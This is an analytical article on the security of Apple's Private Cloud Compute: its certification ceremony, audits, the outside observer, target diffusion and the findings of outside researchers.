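These functions are good at exposing a faulty toolkit. If a bug made it give the wrong answer for 10% of nodes, an auditor who repeated the check on 50 nodes chosen at random would have about a 99.5% chance of finding at least one error. The functions are much worse at finding a single bad server. If one node in a batch of 3,000 has a false result, a random sample of 50 will include it less than 2% of the time.

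### Signatures outside a ceremony

None of these checks would help if somebody could take the HSM out of its safe and secretly sign a certificate. Apple therefore has a control to confirm that the offline HSMs "have not issued any certificates outside of the provisioning ceremony".

Apple doesn't explain how this works, but HSMs commonly keep a log or a counter of the operations they perform. If the counter is at 12,000 at the end of one ceremony and 12,001 at the start of the next, someone has used the key in between. The method works only if nobody can turn the counter back and the check covers every device that holds a copy of the key, including any backups.

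This control detects a rogue certificate only after it has been signed. If Apple holds ceremonies a month apart, a certificate signed the day after one of them could be in use for nearly a month before anyone compares the numbers. The delay could be shorter if Apple also checks the HSMs between ceremonies.

Outsiders could help if Apple published every certificate it issued. Web browsers require something like this for most websites' certificates, and site owners have used the public logs to find certificates they never requested. Apple's June 2024 post describes a log of software measurements but doesn't mention a public list of node certificates.

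### What the certificate lets a phone enforce

The certificate lets a phone enforce the inspection without looking inside the server, by verifying a digital signature in a fraction of a second. The certificate covers keys that depend on the UID in one Secure Enclave, so a copy is useless on another machine, which lacks those keys. The server proves that it has the keys by signing its attestation with them.

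Outsiders can partly check the phone's side of this process. In October 2024, Apple released source code for the component that builds and validates attestations, and for privatecloudcomputed, the background program that uses that component on the user's device. Dittmar and colleagues confirmed that this program handles the validation of a node's attestation. Testing is still worthwhile because outsiders can't rebuild Apple's shipped programs from the source code to confirm that the two match.

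PCC nodes also check one another. Apple can spread a request across several nodes, and the Security Guide's contents list, which ConductAtlas captured, includes a page on nodes that validate other nodes' attestations "on behalf of a user's device". A phone may therefore rely on one node to check another.

The arrangement also prevents Apple's managers from waiving inspection on their own when they are short of capacity, as many companies do, because phones will not use a server that has skipped the ceremony. To put an uninspected server into service, a manager would need the people at the ceremony to certify it anyway.

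### What the phone can't tell

The phone verifies that Apple's authority signed the certificate, but it can't verify that the inspection was thorough or that one took place. The certificate would look the same to the phone if nobody had inspected the server. Apple acknowledges in the audit report that its certificate authority is "only as secure as the inputs into the certificate issuance process".

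In a forum comment that Michael Tsai quoted on his blog in October 2024, Mike Hearn argued that all remote attestation starts from a record that a particular key was generated inside a particular processor, and that there is currently no good way to prove this to a distant user. Anyone who can forge the record can pass off any machine as genuine without the user's device detecting it.

Hearn thought this was a bigger problem for Apple than for conventional confidential computing, in which processors protect data from the company that operates them. There, the chip maker holds the signing keys, and usually a separate company without access to those keys runs the servers and handles users' data. Apple designs the chips, runs the certificate authority and operates the service, so it could in principle certify a key that had never been in a Secure Enclave.

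This account of whom users have to trust seems right. If two companies split the work, abuse would require the cooperation of both, though a government could put pressure on both. One fraudulent node should be able to decrypt only a small share of requests, because each phone encrypts its request for just a few nodes, so Hearn went too far in writing that one false entry is enough "to dismantle the entire architecture". But Apple as a company could certify as many false nodes as it liked, and it also runs the load balancer that proposes nodes to phones.

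The ceremony therefore protects much better against a dishonest employee than against dishonesty by Apple itself, though it can still fail without the whole company being involved.

### A false record that several checks read

An attacker could replace a server's board during shipping and have an accomplice change the serial number in the factory's database to match the new board. If three of the five checks read that database, all three would pass. The software check would also pass if the new board ran an approved release.

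Repeating the checks by hand wouldn't expose this. The operator would query the same web address and get the same false answer. The quorum wouldn't notice either, because its members would see a node that had passed every check.

Only a source that the accomplice couldn't edit would reveal the substitution, such as the manufacturer's own copy of the records, the factory images, or a signature that the factory put on the inventory before the server left. The cross-checking between teams that Apple mentions in its 2024 post is the right defense against this attack, but how well it works depends on how independent the teams' sources are. Two databases that import their entries from the same factory system would both contain its errors.

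### Collusion within the quorum

One dishonest participant shouldn't be able to get a bad server certified, because people from two other teams are present. But if all of them colluded, they could add a signing request for a key they had generated on an ordinary computer, and the authority would sign it along with 3,000 legitimate requests. They could then run any software behind that key and sign attestations listing an approved release.

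The HSM control would miss this, since it detects certificates issued outside a ceremony and this one was issued during one. The toolkit's version check wouldn't help, because the colluders carry it out. An outside observer watching closely might notice the extra request. Otherwise, the best chance of detection is that someone who wasn't at the ceremony compares the certificates with the delivery records and finds 3,001 certificates for 3,000 servers. The colluders could make the counts match by leaving out one genuine server, although someone might then ask why it never entered service.

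The three-team rule could fail even if the teams don't all collude. If one person runs the toolkit while the others watch a screen that shows thousands of passes, the others may approve whatever that person presents. The rule works best if each team can run the checks on its own computer and compare the results before anyone signs. Apple's description does not specify whether they do this.

### A server altered after certification

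If a technician opens a certified server and adds a component that copies data, the server's keys, software and certificate stay the same, so phones keep sending it requests.

If the technician instead replaced the whole processor, the new chip would have a different UID and couldn't produce the certified keys, so phones would reject it until it had been through its own ceremony. The certificate therefore protects against replacing the chip but not against adding something next to it.

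The original ceremony can't reveal a component added later. Reading the tamper switch while the server is in use might reveal it, as might access records or a later physical inspection. In the audit report, Apple says that its description covers the "ongoing verification" of nodes as well as their provisioning, but the checks it describes take place before a certificate is issued. Staff could use the toolkit to repeat the checks on a node in service. However, Apple presents that function as a way to test the toolkit, and checks that only consult records wouldn't find a component that isn't in them.

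Apple's fallback, target diffusion, limits the damage but doesn't reveal that the server has changed.

### Renewal and revocation

A certificate normally stops working when it reaches the expiry date written into it or when the authority revokes it early. Apple describes neither for PCC nodes in the June 2024 post or in the running text of the two audit reports. Such rules would naturally belong in the Security Guide's appendix on the contents and validation of an attestation bundle, and the five checks on its "Hardware Integrity" page.

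Expiry would help most with servers altered after certification. If certificates lasted a year and renewal required a new physical inspection, an implant added at a random time would face inspection after about six months on average. Renewal that only repeated the database queries and signed again would do almost nothing against an implant.

If Apple found an altered server, it would want to revoke that server's certificate quickly, and perhaps the certificates of every server that traveled in the same truck. Phones would then need a way to reject the revoked certificates, such as checking a list of them or requiring each server to show a recent approval. Apple could instead stop the load balancer from offering the suspect servers. That would be enough in most cases, but not against an attacker who also controls the load balancer, because phones would still accept the old certificates.

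## The third-party observer and the published audits

If all three Apple teams at a certificate ceremony colluded, only an outsider would be likely to object. Apple wrote in June 2024 that an outside observer monitors its process. It has since published audit reports in which Ernst & Young (EY) gives an opinion on how Apple prepares its servers. Almost nothing is known about the observer. The audits are far better documented, but they cover less than a quick reading suggests.

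### What Apple has disclosed about the observer

Apple mentions the observer in only half a sentence of its June 2024 post. No name, mandate or report for the observer appears to be public. The observer could be one person, a security laboratory or a firm that sends different staff each time.

A commenter called abalone described a slightly larger role for the observer in *Private Cloud Compute Security Guide*, a forum thread started by djoldman in November 2024. Abalone wrote that the ceremony involves people from three Apple units "plus the auditor". This is secondhand, but the three units match the three teams that Apple later described in its audit reports. If abalone is right, the observer is at least present when Apple issues certificates. That still wouldn't put anyone from outside Apple in the factory during imaging and sealing.

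EY could be the observer, though neither company has said so. Apple writes in the audit reports that verifying the ceremony toolkit requires "observing, inspecting, and re-performing" its controls. These are ordinary auditing techniques, so EY's staff may well have attended ceremonies. EY also has to be independent of Apple, which would fit the phrase "not affiliated". But "monitored" suggests someone who attends regularly, and an auditor can do much of its testing afterwards from records.

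Apple also wrote in October 2024 that it had given unnamed "third-party auditors" early access to its research tools, including the Virtual Research Environment. Those are software tools, so the auditors were probably not inspecting servers, and nothing connects them to the observer.

Apple's commitment to a three-team quorum, as given in the audit reports, doesn't mention anyone from outside the company. Under that wording, Apple could hold a ceremony without the observer and still keep the commitment that EY examined.

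### What a witness can establish

Companies often invite witnesses to ceremonies that use important signing keys. Encryption Consulting's *What Is a Key Ceremony, and Why Does It Matter?* describes the usual arrangement, in which witnesses watch each step, confirm that everyone followed the script and sign the log. The witnesses may be independent staff or, for some public certificate authorities, an external auditor. Only the administrator may depart from the script, and must first pause to write down the reason.

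A witness to one of Apple's ceremonies could confirm that the three teams were present, that they checked the toolkit's version, and that the number of certificates matched the number of servers that passed.

The observer couldn't tell from this whether the script was any good. Like the three teams, the observer would miss a false serial number in the factory's database. To catch it, the observer would need separate access to the factory's records, or permission to choose a server and have someone open it. Apple hasn't said whether the observer has either.

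The chance that the observer is present when a group cheats also depends on how often the observer attends and who knows the schedule. Suppose the observer attends a quarter of all ceremonies, chosen at random and without notice. A group that cheats at one ceremony has a 25% chance of doing so in front of the observer. If it cheats at eight, the chance that the observer attends at least one of them is 1 − 0.75⁸, or about 90%. If the group knows the schedule, it can wait for a ceremony the observer won't attend, and the chance falls to zero.

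An observer who attends every ceremony avoids this problem, but after watching thousands of successful checks may not notice an unusual one. The observer also needs enough technical knowledge to recognize when an explanation for a failed check makes no sense.

### Who hears about a failure

Apple presumably pays the observer, as companies usually pay for their own inspections. How much this matters depends on the other terms of the contract. The observer is in a weak position if Apple can dismiss them at any time and they may report problems only to the managers running the project. Reporting to Apple's board, or being allowed to publish a warning, would strengthen their position.

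Hearn also raised this problem in his October 2024 comment on a forum thread posted by todsacerdoti. He credited Apple with involving many employees and an outside auditor, but pointed out that the auditor takes part in a process that Apple controls. He argued that the arrangement would protect users from Apple itself only if employees became whistleblowers or the auditor was "willing and able to shut down Apple Intelligence". He doubted that either would happen, given Apple's lawyers and its reputation for secrecy.

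In the same thread, one person defended the controls in a reply, arguing that they force an attacker inside Apple to make explicit claims, such as a record that a certain chip came from a certain factory, which may later be proved false. The attacker also needs several people to cooperate, and any of them might refuse or talk.

In djoldman's thread, a commenter called derefr suggested that a company could give an outsider real power by signing a contract that obliges a law firm to refuse some of the company's later instructions, much as a trustee must refuse to hand over a trust's assets early. Apple could apply this idea to its ceremony by giving the observer one of the smart cards needed to unlock the signing device, with a duty to withhold it if the checks were unsatisfactory. Apple's managers would then have to break the contract or get around the device to certify a server over the observer's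 objection. There is no sign that Apple has done this, since the quorum it describes contains only its own teams.

Abalone thought that critics were asking too much, and that the ceremony exists to stop a rogue employee rather than to prove that the whole company is honest. This is a fair reading of the design, and it makes the observer more useful than Hearn's argument implies. Apple's management wants to catch a rogue employee, so even an observer who reports only to management could help. But an anonymous observer who publishes nothing offers very little reassurance to people who worry about Apple itself, or about a government that orders Apple to cooperate in secret.

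### What EY examined

The audits include names, dates and a signed opinion. On July 20, 2026, Apple listed four SOC 3 reports on what it calls the Private Cloud Compute Provisioning System. Provisioning means getting a node ready for service, and the system includes the ceremony and the controls that feed into it. The table compares the first report with the most recent.

| | First report | Fourth report |
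|---|---|---|
| Period examined | July 31, 2024 to July 31, 2025 | May 1, 2025 to April 30, 2026 |
| Date of EY's opinion | February 4, 2026 | June 25, 2026 |
| Delay after the period ended | About six months | Eight weeks |
| EY's description of its task | An opinion on management's assertion | An opinion on the controls |
| EY's conclusion | Controls were effective, to provide reasonable assurance | The same |
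| Outside data-center companies whose controls EY did not examine | Digital Realty, Equinix, NEXTDC | The same |

Together the two periods cover 21 months without a gap. The first began seven weeks after Apple announced PCC, and EY's examination does not cover the ceremonies of any servers Apple certified before that period.

Management's assertion is a signed statement in which Apple says that its controls worked. In the first report, Ernst & Young (EY) described its job as judging that statement, while in the later one it described its job as judging the controls directly. The change is probably minor, because in both reports EY lists testing the controls among its procedures and words its opinion identically apart from the dates.

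EY used criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) to judge whether Apple's controls were "effective", meaning that they gave reasonable assurance that Apple met its own commitments. Reasonable assurance is a high level of confidence but not certainty, partly because auditors normally test samples. EY didn't compare Apple's process with the best possible design. Apple wrote the commitments, designed the controls and chose which categories of criteria to apply.

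Of the five categories of criteria, Apple chose security, processing integrity and confidentiality, and left out availability and privacy. Leaving out privacy matters less than it might seem, because that category deals largely with how a company gives notice, obtains consent and handles people's requests about their data, and little of that happens while Apple prepares a server.

The commitments are fairly specific. Under processing integrity, Apple promises the three-team quorum and the check for certificates signed outside a ceremony. If staff had regularly held ceremonies with only two teams, EY should have found out. Under confidentiality, Apple promises that a node will enter a restricted mode before it handles users' data, which prevents staff from running debugging or administrative commands on it.

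EY gives no opinion on Apple's wider cybersecurity program or on the performance and integrity of its AI services. The whole inspection depends on the phone refusing to use a server without a certificate, but EY didn't test this refusal because the examination excludes Apple's devices.

### The missing list of tests

A SOC 2 Type 2 report is longer than a SOC 3 report and includes the list of tests that a SOC 3 report omits. For example, QuesTek's *System and Organization Controls Report (SOC 2 Type 2)* (2026), on a digital platform from a much smaller company than Apple, has a section listing the criteria, the related controls and the tests of those controls.

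A SOC 2 report usually lists the exceptions too, meaning the individual tests that a company failed. An auditor can find a few exceptions and still conclude that the controls were effective overall. Suppose that EY examined the records of 20 ceremonies and found that one team had left one of them early. Readers of a SOC 2 report could see this and judge whether it mattered, while readers of a SOC 3 report would see only the favorable opinion.

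Amazon's cloud business lets customers download its detailed SOC reports after signing in, and it also offers a SOC 3 (AWS, 2026, *Spring 2026 SOC 1, 2, and 3 reports are now available*). Apple's page for PCC offers only SOC 3 reports. Apple has some reason for caution, since a full list of tests could help an attacker find the gaps. It could still show the list to selected researchers under a confidentiality agreement.

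The missing detail matters most for the imaging and the tamper switch. The running text of the two reports doesn't name either of them, or the observer. Both reports show five checks in a figure, and one of these may use the images or the switch. EY's opinion also covers Apple's broader commitment to validate each server physically, so EY might have tested these steps as part of that. But a favorable opinion on the whole system doesn't confirm a step that the text leaves out, so for now the imaging and the switch remain Apple's claims.

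### Rented space in other companies' data centers

The shared data centers run by Digital Realty, Equinix and NEXTDC are colocation sites, where a company rents space, power and cooling for its own machines. EY writes that it hasn't evaluated whether these sites have the physical security controls that Apple expects.

Apple lists those expected controls in its description of the system:

- An authorized person approves each individual's access to the data center, and suitable staff review the access list every quarter.
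- The site withdraws access within 24 hours after it deactivates an employee's or vendor's record.
- Electronic locks and cameras cover the entrances to the areas that contain servers.
- Staff log security incidents, rate their severity and track them until they resolve them.

Apple obtains and reviews the three companies' own audit reports once a year. A user who trusts the locks at an Equinix site is therefore relying on Equinix's auditor to do good work and on Apple to read the report carefully. This is a normal way to divide up an audit, because EY could hardly inspect every building itself.

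For PCC, though, it leaves a gap that matters, because control over who can reach the rack is one of the few protections against someone adding a component to a server after certification. The expected controls also cover only entry to the room. They can show that an authorized technician entered and when, but not what the technician did to the server.

Apple doesn't say how many of its nodes are in these buildings, so readers can't tell whether EY's opinion leaves out physical security for a small part of the fleet or much of it.

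In June 2026, Apple announced that it was extending PCC to "third-party data centers for the first time", meaning Google's. Taken literally, the announcement conflicts with audit reports that place PCC in colocation facilities during the previous two years. Apple presumably meant that PCC would run for the first time on another company's cloud, rather than on Apple's own machines in rented space. A reader who saw only the announcement might conclude that Apple controlled every building that had housed the earlier servers.

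### Who may rely on the reports

EY prepared the reports for three groups, none of which includes ordinary iPhone owners: Apple's management, business customers in the Apple for Enterprise program, and members of the Apple Security Research Device Program, through which Apple lends special iPhones to researchers.

A notice at the front of the report tells other readers that they "may not rely on" it, that they use it at their own risk and that they give up any claim against EY. It also forbids them to share the report or refer to EY publicly in connection with it. This ban is strange because Apple offers the report for download on its website, and anyone who obeyed the ban would find it hard to criticize the audit in public.

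Accountants use such terms to avoid lawsuits from people who never hired them, so the notice isn't evidence that EY did poor work. But it would make it hard for a user whose data leaked from an altered server to hold EY responsible, so the firm's main incentives to be thorough are professional rules and its reputation.

EY also audits Apple's finances, according to Apple's *2025 Form 10-K* (2025), so a dispute over server inspections could put that business at risk. But EY would risk embarrassment far beyond this job if it approved controls that didn't exist, so outright fabrication seems unlikely. It seems more likely that EY would judge a borderline case generously, and a reader of the SOC 3 report would have no way to detect that.

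### The attacker whom EY lists as a limitation

Near the end of its opinion, EY gives examples of what controls may fail to stop: persistent attackers with the resources for "advanced technical means" and sophisticated social engineering (tricking or manipulating staff), and a vulnerability that a manufacturer designed into a component.

Apple's threat model includes this kind of attacker. EY uses the same examples in both reports, and they read like standard wording that could go in almost any security audit. Still, their overlap with Apple's threat model shows that EY's opinion can establish little about the hardest attacks.

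An audit of the records is good at finding steps that people skipped or did badly, but it can't show whether a skilled attacker could beat a step that people did properly. For example, a spy agency could hide a component inside a chip package before the package reaches the factory. If staff imaged the board and found nothing wrong, and all five checks passed, the three teams would still attend the ceremony and the offline authority would still sign the certificate. An auditor who examined every record would correctly conclude that the staff had followed the process. To test whether a step can be beaten, somebody would have to attack it, for instance by planting an altered server in a shipment and seeing whether anyone noticed. The reports don't mention such a test.

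For most companies, the manufacturer example refers to a supplier's product, such as a processor with a flaw that the buyer can't see. For PCC, the manufacturer is Apple, and every other component depends on Apple's own chip. The audit doesn't provide independent assurance that Apple designed the Secure Enclave correctly.

### What the audits add

Even with these limits, the audits are better evidence than Apple's word alone. Apple commissioned outsiders to test controls that it could have kept entirely private, and it published their opinions. The audits also cover how the controls operated over a full year. Hiding poor practices for that long, through staff changes and server shortages, is much harder than hiding them during a one-day inspection.

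The periods of the quarterly reports overlap heavily. All four reports on Apple's list cover May, June and July 2025, and each new report adds only three months. EY didn't necessarily test the shared months four times, since auditors can reuse evidence. Quarterly reports should reveal a lapse sooner than a yearly audit would, provided EY also keeps the delay before publication short.

The published descriptions give outsiders claims they can hold Apple to. Before the first report, a critic could complain only that "extensive revalidation" was vague. Apple has since committed itself to three teams, five checks and a control on its signing devices, so a former employee who saw a ceremony with one team missing could contradict a specific statement.

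Because the reports come out on a regular schedule, anyone following them would also notice if Apple skipped a quarter or if EY issued a qualified opinion (one that states where the controls fell short). Readers can next look for a change in scope. Apple announced its expansion to Google's data centers on June 8, 2026, after the fourth report's period had ended, so that report can't show whether EY will examine how servers there enter service.

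## How much one compromised server would reveal

Since a small, sophisticated attack might escape every inspection, as Apple concedes, the company also tries to limit what such an attack would gain.

In its June 2024 post, Apple contrasts PCC with an ordinary cloud service, in which every application server holds credentials for the whole user database. Anyone who takes over one of those servers can read any user's data, even if that user isn't connected. A PCC node deletes each request after answering it, so an attacker who takes over a node gets mainly the requests that arrive afterwards. Apple also uses a method called target diffusion, which is meant to keep the attacker from choosing whose requests those are. Reaching a particular person should then take an attack so wide that Apple would probably notice it.

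### How target diffusion works

The phone leaves personal information about the user and the device out of a request's metadata, the only part that the load balancer and other routing machines can read. The metadata identifies the model that the request needs.

Apple still has to check that the sender is allowed to use PCC, and it uses a blind-signed token to do so. In simplified form, the signer has a public exponent *e* and a secret exponent *d*. Raising a number to the power *e* and then to the power *d*, modulo a large public number, gives back the original number. The phone picks a random token *t* and a second random number *r*, and sends the signer *t*·*r*ᵉ. The signer raises this to the power *d* and returns *t*ᵈ·*r*. The phone divides by *r* to get *t*ᵈ, a valid signature on *t*. Because the signer never received *t* itself, it can't recognize the token when the phone later uses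 it.

Apple issues tokens in two rounds, as Dittmar and colleagues describe. An identity service first gives each device a longer-lived token. The device then exchanges that token for a batch of single-use ones and attaches one to the outside of each request. It sends the longer-lived token inside the encrypted part, which only a node can read.

The outside relay hides the phone's network address from Apple, and the relay's operator can't read the request. Fastly and Cloudflare operate the relay, according to *private ai clouds are the future of inference*. If either company colluded with Apple, the two could identify who sent a request and route that person's requests to a compromised node.

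An attacker might also identify the sender by matching the times at which messages enter and leave a relay. *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025), written for the security firm NCC Group, reported a timing weakness of this kind in Google's similar system and rated it hard to exploit.

Finally, the phone encrypts the request only for nodes on the load balancer's list that pass the phone's checks. The load balancer has no information about who is asking, so it can't target a particular person with a special list.

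### The share of requests at risk

Suppose PCC has *N* nodes, an attacker has compromised *c* of them, and the phone encrypts each request for *k* nodes chosen at random. There are C(*N*, *k*) possible lists, and C(*N* − *c*, *k*) of them contain no compromised node. The chance that at least one compromised node could decrypt the request is therefore:

1 − C(*N* − *c*, *k*) / C(*N*, *k*)

With a single compromised node, this is *k*/*N*. But only one of the *k* nodes normally has to answer the request, so the chance that a compromised node receives it is lower, at *c*/*N*.

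Apple doesn't give *N* or *k* in its 2024 post. The table uses invented values of 10,000 nodes and lists of 50.

| Compromised nodes | Could decrypt a given request | Receives a given request | Could decrypt at least one of 100 | Receives at least one of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 0.01% | 39% | 1% |
| 10 | 4.9% | 0.1% | 99.3% | 10% |
| 100 | 40% | 1% | Over 99.9% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 99.5% | 10% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

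Which column applies depends on the attack. A component that copies data while the node works captures only the requests the node receives. To read requests sent to other nodes, the attacker needs a copy of the encrypted traffic and some way to use the compromised node's decryption key. If nobody can extract that key, as Apple guarantees, the "receives" columns are the realistic ones for most attackers, and they are far more reassuring.

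The real figures could be worse than these because PCC doesn't choose nodes purely at random. Dittmar and colleagues write that it selects them at random, but Apple says the load balancer picks the nodes most likely to be ready. An attacker might exploit this by making a compromised node appear idle, so that it is included on more lists. The pool may also be much smaller than the fleet, since a request can go only to nodes that run the right model. If 1,000 nodes run a given model, one compromised node could decrypt 5% of the requests for it and would receive 0.1%.

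Newer features may send a single task through several nodes. The Security Guide's contents list, which ConductAtlas captured, includes an agent that coordinates tools "across PCC nodes". If a task passes in readable form through five nodes instead of one, the chance that it reaches a single compromised node rises from 0.01% to 0.05%. Another agent on the list holds conversations over a persistent connection. If one node handles the whole conversation, an attacker who controls a single node would get either all of it or none of it, so each message wouldn't have a separate chance of being exposed.

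### What happens over many requests

A 0.5% risk per request adds up because people use these features repeatedly. After 100 independent requests, the chance that one compromised node could have decrypted at least one of them is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 39%.

How quickly someone reaches 100 requests depends on their habits. Dittmar and colleagues write that once a user turns on Apple Intelligence, all their emails go to PCC for summarizing. But their own list of features shows that Mail's automatic previews run on the device and only the fuller summaries use PCC. A heavy user might plausibly send 20 requests a day and reach 100 in five days. At that rate, the user would send 7,300 requests in a year, and one compromised node out of 10,000 would have about a 52% chance of receiving at least one.

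Target diffusion is therefore meant to prevent an attacker from steering a particular person's data to a compromised node, though the data could still end up there. The attacker has to wait for the person's request to arrive, without knowing in advance which request it will be, and then recognize it among everyone else's.

An attacker may find it easy to recognize a particular user's data. Trail of Bits pointed out that Apple can strip personal information from the metadata but has virtually no way to strip all of it from the text the model has to read. An email usually contains the names of the sender and recipient, so an attacker looking for a certain journalist could search the captured text for the journalist's name. The guide's contents list also includes a feature that describes home security camera recordings, which could show a user's face or front door.

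A compromised node may also be able to link separate requests. Dittmar and colleagues found that a node receives enough token data to tell which ones came from the same device. If one of those requests contains a name, the attacker can attach that name to the rest.

Some attackers don't care whose data they get. If PCC answered 100 million requests a day, again an invented figure, one of 10,000 nodes would handle about 10,000 of them. That would be enough for a criminal looking for passwords or bank details, and target diffusion doesn't reduce that number.

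### An attacker who also controls the load balancer

An attacker who controlled both a node and the load balancer could put that node on every list the load balancer sends out, even though the load balancer can't tell users apart. The node's certificate and attestation would pass each phone's checks, so the phone would wrap a key for it. If the attacker could also use the node's decryption key on copied traffic, they could read every request instead of 0.5%. An implant in a working node would expose far fewer requests, because one machine can process only so many.

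Apple answers that the load balancer's choices are "statistically auditable". With the values in the table, an honest load balancer would put each node on about 0.5% of lists. In 20,000 lists, a node should appear about 100 times, give or take 10, so one that appeared 200 times would stand out. Favoritism is harder to detect in 2,000 lists. A node that the attacker had favored twofold would appear about 20 times instead of 10, but more than 30 of the 10,000 honest nodes would also appear at least 20 times by chance.

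Trail of Bits doubted that such an audit would work, arguing that an attacker with this much control should be able to fake the distribution of nodes unless the auditing happens "at the network level". For example, if the auditors rely on the load balancer's log, the attacker can log evenly spread choices while sending phones different ones.

The objection is convincing against an audit of the load balancer's records, but much weaker against an audit that collects the lists from somewhere the attacker can't edit them, such as users' devices. Even then, the auditors need to know what the lists look like when no one is biasing them. Node readiness varies with the time of day and the model, so some uncompromised nodes will appear more often than others, and an attacker could hide a modest bias in that variation.

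A bias targeted at one person would be even harder to find. An attacker who learned who was asking, perhaps through the relay, could put the compromised node only on that person's lists. The statistics for the whole fleet would look normal, and only the lists sent to that person's phone would show the bias. Trail of Bits thought it unlikely that anyone would exploit both the load balancer and an information leak of this kind, because the cost would be prohibitive for attackers other than states. This is only partly reassuring, because Apple designed target diffusion with exceptionally sophisticated attackers in mind.

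Trail of Bits published its doubt about statistical auditing within days of Apple's announcement, months before Apple released the Security Guide in October 2024. Apple wrote at the release that the guide explains how PCC authenticates and routes requests to provide non-targetability. Any reply to the doubt would belong on the guide's "Non-Targetability" and "Anticipating Attacks" pages.

EY's audits don't fill this gap, because the load balancer's choices fall outside the provisioning system that Apple gives as their subject.

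Users might be able to do part of such an audit themselves. Apple lets Mac owners export a report of the requests their computer has sent to PCC in the past 15 minutes or seven days. If the report identifies every node on each list, about 143 volunteers who each sent 20 requests a day could collect 20,000 lists in a week. They would have to remove anything private before pooling their reports. The volunteers would also need to include the likely targets, because a bias against one person wouldn't show up in anyone else's report.

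### How good the inspection has to be

Target diffusion forces some attackers to alter many servers, which gives Apple's inspectors more chances to find one. How much this helps depends on what the attacker wants. The table uses the same invented fleet of 10,000 nodes and assumes that a targeted person sends 20 requests a day. The last column shows how often inspection would have to catch an altered server for Apple to have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

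| What the attacker wants | Servers to alter | Catch rate needed per server |
|---|---|---|
| A steady supply of strangers' requests | 1 | 95% |
| An even chance of at least one request from a chosen person within a year | 1 | 95% |
| An even chance of at least one request from that person within a week | 50 | 6% |
| A 10% chance of one particular message, with implants | 1,000 | 0.3% |
| A 10% chance of one particular message, with usable keys and copied traffic | 21 | 13% |

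Even poor inspection should therefore protect a particular message from an attacker who relies on implants, which supports Apple's claim about targeting. To stop an attacker who wants strangers' data, or who can wait a year for something from a chosen person, inspection has to be good enough to catch a single altered server, and Apple doesn't claim that it is.

As with the factory images, the low catch rates hold only if inspection has an independent chance of catching each compromised server. A corrupted reference image or collusion at a certificate ceremony could let many bad servers through together, and target diffusion offers little protection once a large part of the fleet is compromised. Apple should therefore worry most about such failures, even if an occasional bad server gets through inspection as a result.

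Apple can also reduce the damage from the occasional compromised server by finding it sooner. If Apple removed the server after 30 days, the server would have had about a 6% chance of receiving any request from the person who sends 20 a day, compared with 52% over a full year. Checks on servers already in use, such as regular readings of the tamper switch and repeat inspections, could therefore protect that person more than another check on arrival.

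## What outside security researchers tested and concluded

Nobody outside Apple appears to have published a test of its imaging, seals or tamper switches, so there are no real catch rates to use in such calculations. Some outside researchers have reviewed PCC's design on paper, others have experimented with the software on users' devices, and one found a serious flaw in a virtual copy of the server. Their work is only indirect evidence about the hardware steps, but it shows how closely Apple's descriptions match its running servers and what can still go wrong on a server that has passed every inspection.

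### Reviews of the design

In June 2024, Apple had not yet released any PCC software, so Trail of Bits reviewed the design from Apple's post alone and warned that it might have misread some of the wording. It called it "excellent" that Apple's threat model included an attacker with physical access, because threat models for machine learning sometimes overlook the physical layer. It didn't comment on the imaging, the seal or the switch.

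Its main reservation about the hardware was that Apple "effectively owns the attestation keys", which limits how much attestation can assure users. Apple decides which keys to certify, though it doesn't hold each node's private key. Hearn made much the same objection in more detail that October.

Trail of Bits also gave an example of a weakness that no inspection would find. Earlier in 2024, it had disclosed LeftoverLocals, a flaw in some graphics processors that let one program read another's leftover data, including a language model's output. Apple's M2 chips still had the flaw at the time of the review, and PCC reportedly ran on the M2 Ultra before the M5. Comparing a chip with its reference image would not reveal a design flaw, because every chip of that model has the same flaw. The risk to PCC was probably small, since an attacker would have to run a program on the same node as the victim's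 request, and nodes run only software that Apple has approved.

For the wider security questions, Trail of Bits recommended a June 2024 thread on X by Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University. It credited him with pointing out that Apple had left unclear which parts of the software it would release for inspection. In a later post, *Let's talk about AI and end-to-end encryption* (2025), Green called PCC a "vastly weaker guarantee than encryption" because it depends on Apple getting many complicated hardware and software features right, rather than on mathematics. He still thought PCC was much better than services whose employees can presumably log in to the servers.

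In June 2026, the day after Apple announced that it was extending PCC to Google's servers, Green wrote *Apple's Siri AI or more shouting into the void about private agents* (2026). He thought the new arrangement was probably good enough to keep both companies away from users' data, but left open whether it would stop Cozy Bear, a hacking group linked to Russian intelligence. He worried more that an assistant that can search the web or send messages may reveal private facts in its queries. Inspecting the server would not prevent this. A commenter replied that Apple's agents have no access to the public internet, but hadn't kept links to the sources.

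The Cloud Security Alliance's *Apple Intelligence Private Cloud Compute PCC Initial Threat Modeling* also analyzes the system on paper, without testing it. It lists physical access to nodes as a possible route of attack and gives the example of a cold boot attack, in which someone restarts a computer and reads what remains in its memory. On many servers, an attacker can also remove the memory modules and read them in another machine. That would be much harder with Apple's M-series chips, which have their memory in the same package as the processor.

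### Experiments with altered tokens

Dittmar and colleagues could go further than the reviewers because they tested a service that was already running. On a Mac mini, they switched off a feature that protects system programs, then watched the messages those programs exchanged. They confirmed their results on an iPhone set up for security research. Both devices follow the protocol Apple published.

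Each request to Apple's servers carries two tokens, one longer-lived and one single-use. The researchers could alter these tokens and see which requests got an answer, but they couldn't look inside the servers.

| What the researchers changed | What happened |
|---|---|
| Swapped in one or both tokens from another Mac | The requests worked, although Apple's documentation described a check that the two tokens belong together |
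| Used expired single-use tokens | The request failed |
| Used a single-use token again | It worked between two and five times, then stopped |
| Replaced the whole longer-lived token with zeros | The request failed |
| Replaced only its type, random number and signature with zeros | The request worked |

The last result is the most surprising, because a token's signature is supposed to prove that Apple's service issued it. Apple's published source code for the nodes verifies this signature, but the servers apparently skipped the check. The researchers couldn't tell why from outside. A setting might turn the check off, or the program on the servers might differ from the published code.

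None of this gives an attacker access to anyone else's request. An attacker still needs a valid single-use token to send a request, and the node receives the longer-lived token mainly so that Apple can act against abuse in future. The reuse may also have an innocent cause, such as a delay in updating Apple's records. Apple has to keep a record of every used token until it expires in order to reject repeats, and a few would get through if that record updated slowly.

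The researchers reported the problems to Apple before submitting their paper. Apple thanked them and clarified its documentation, but it didn't change the protocol or the checks.

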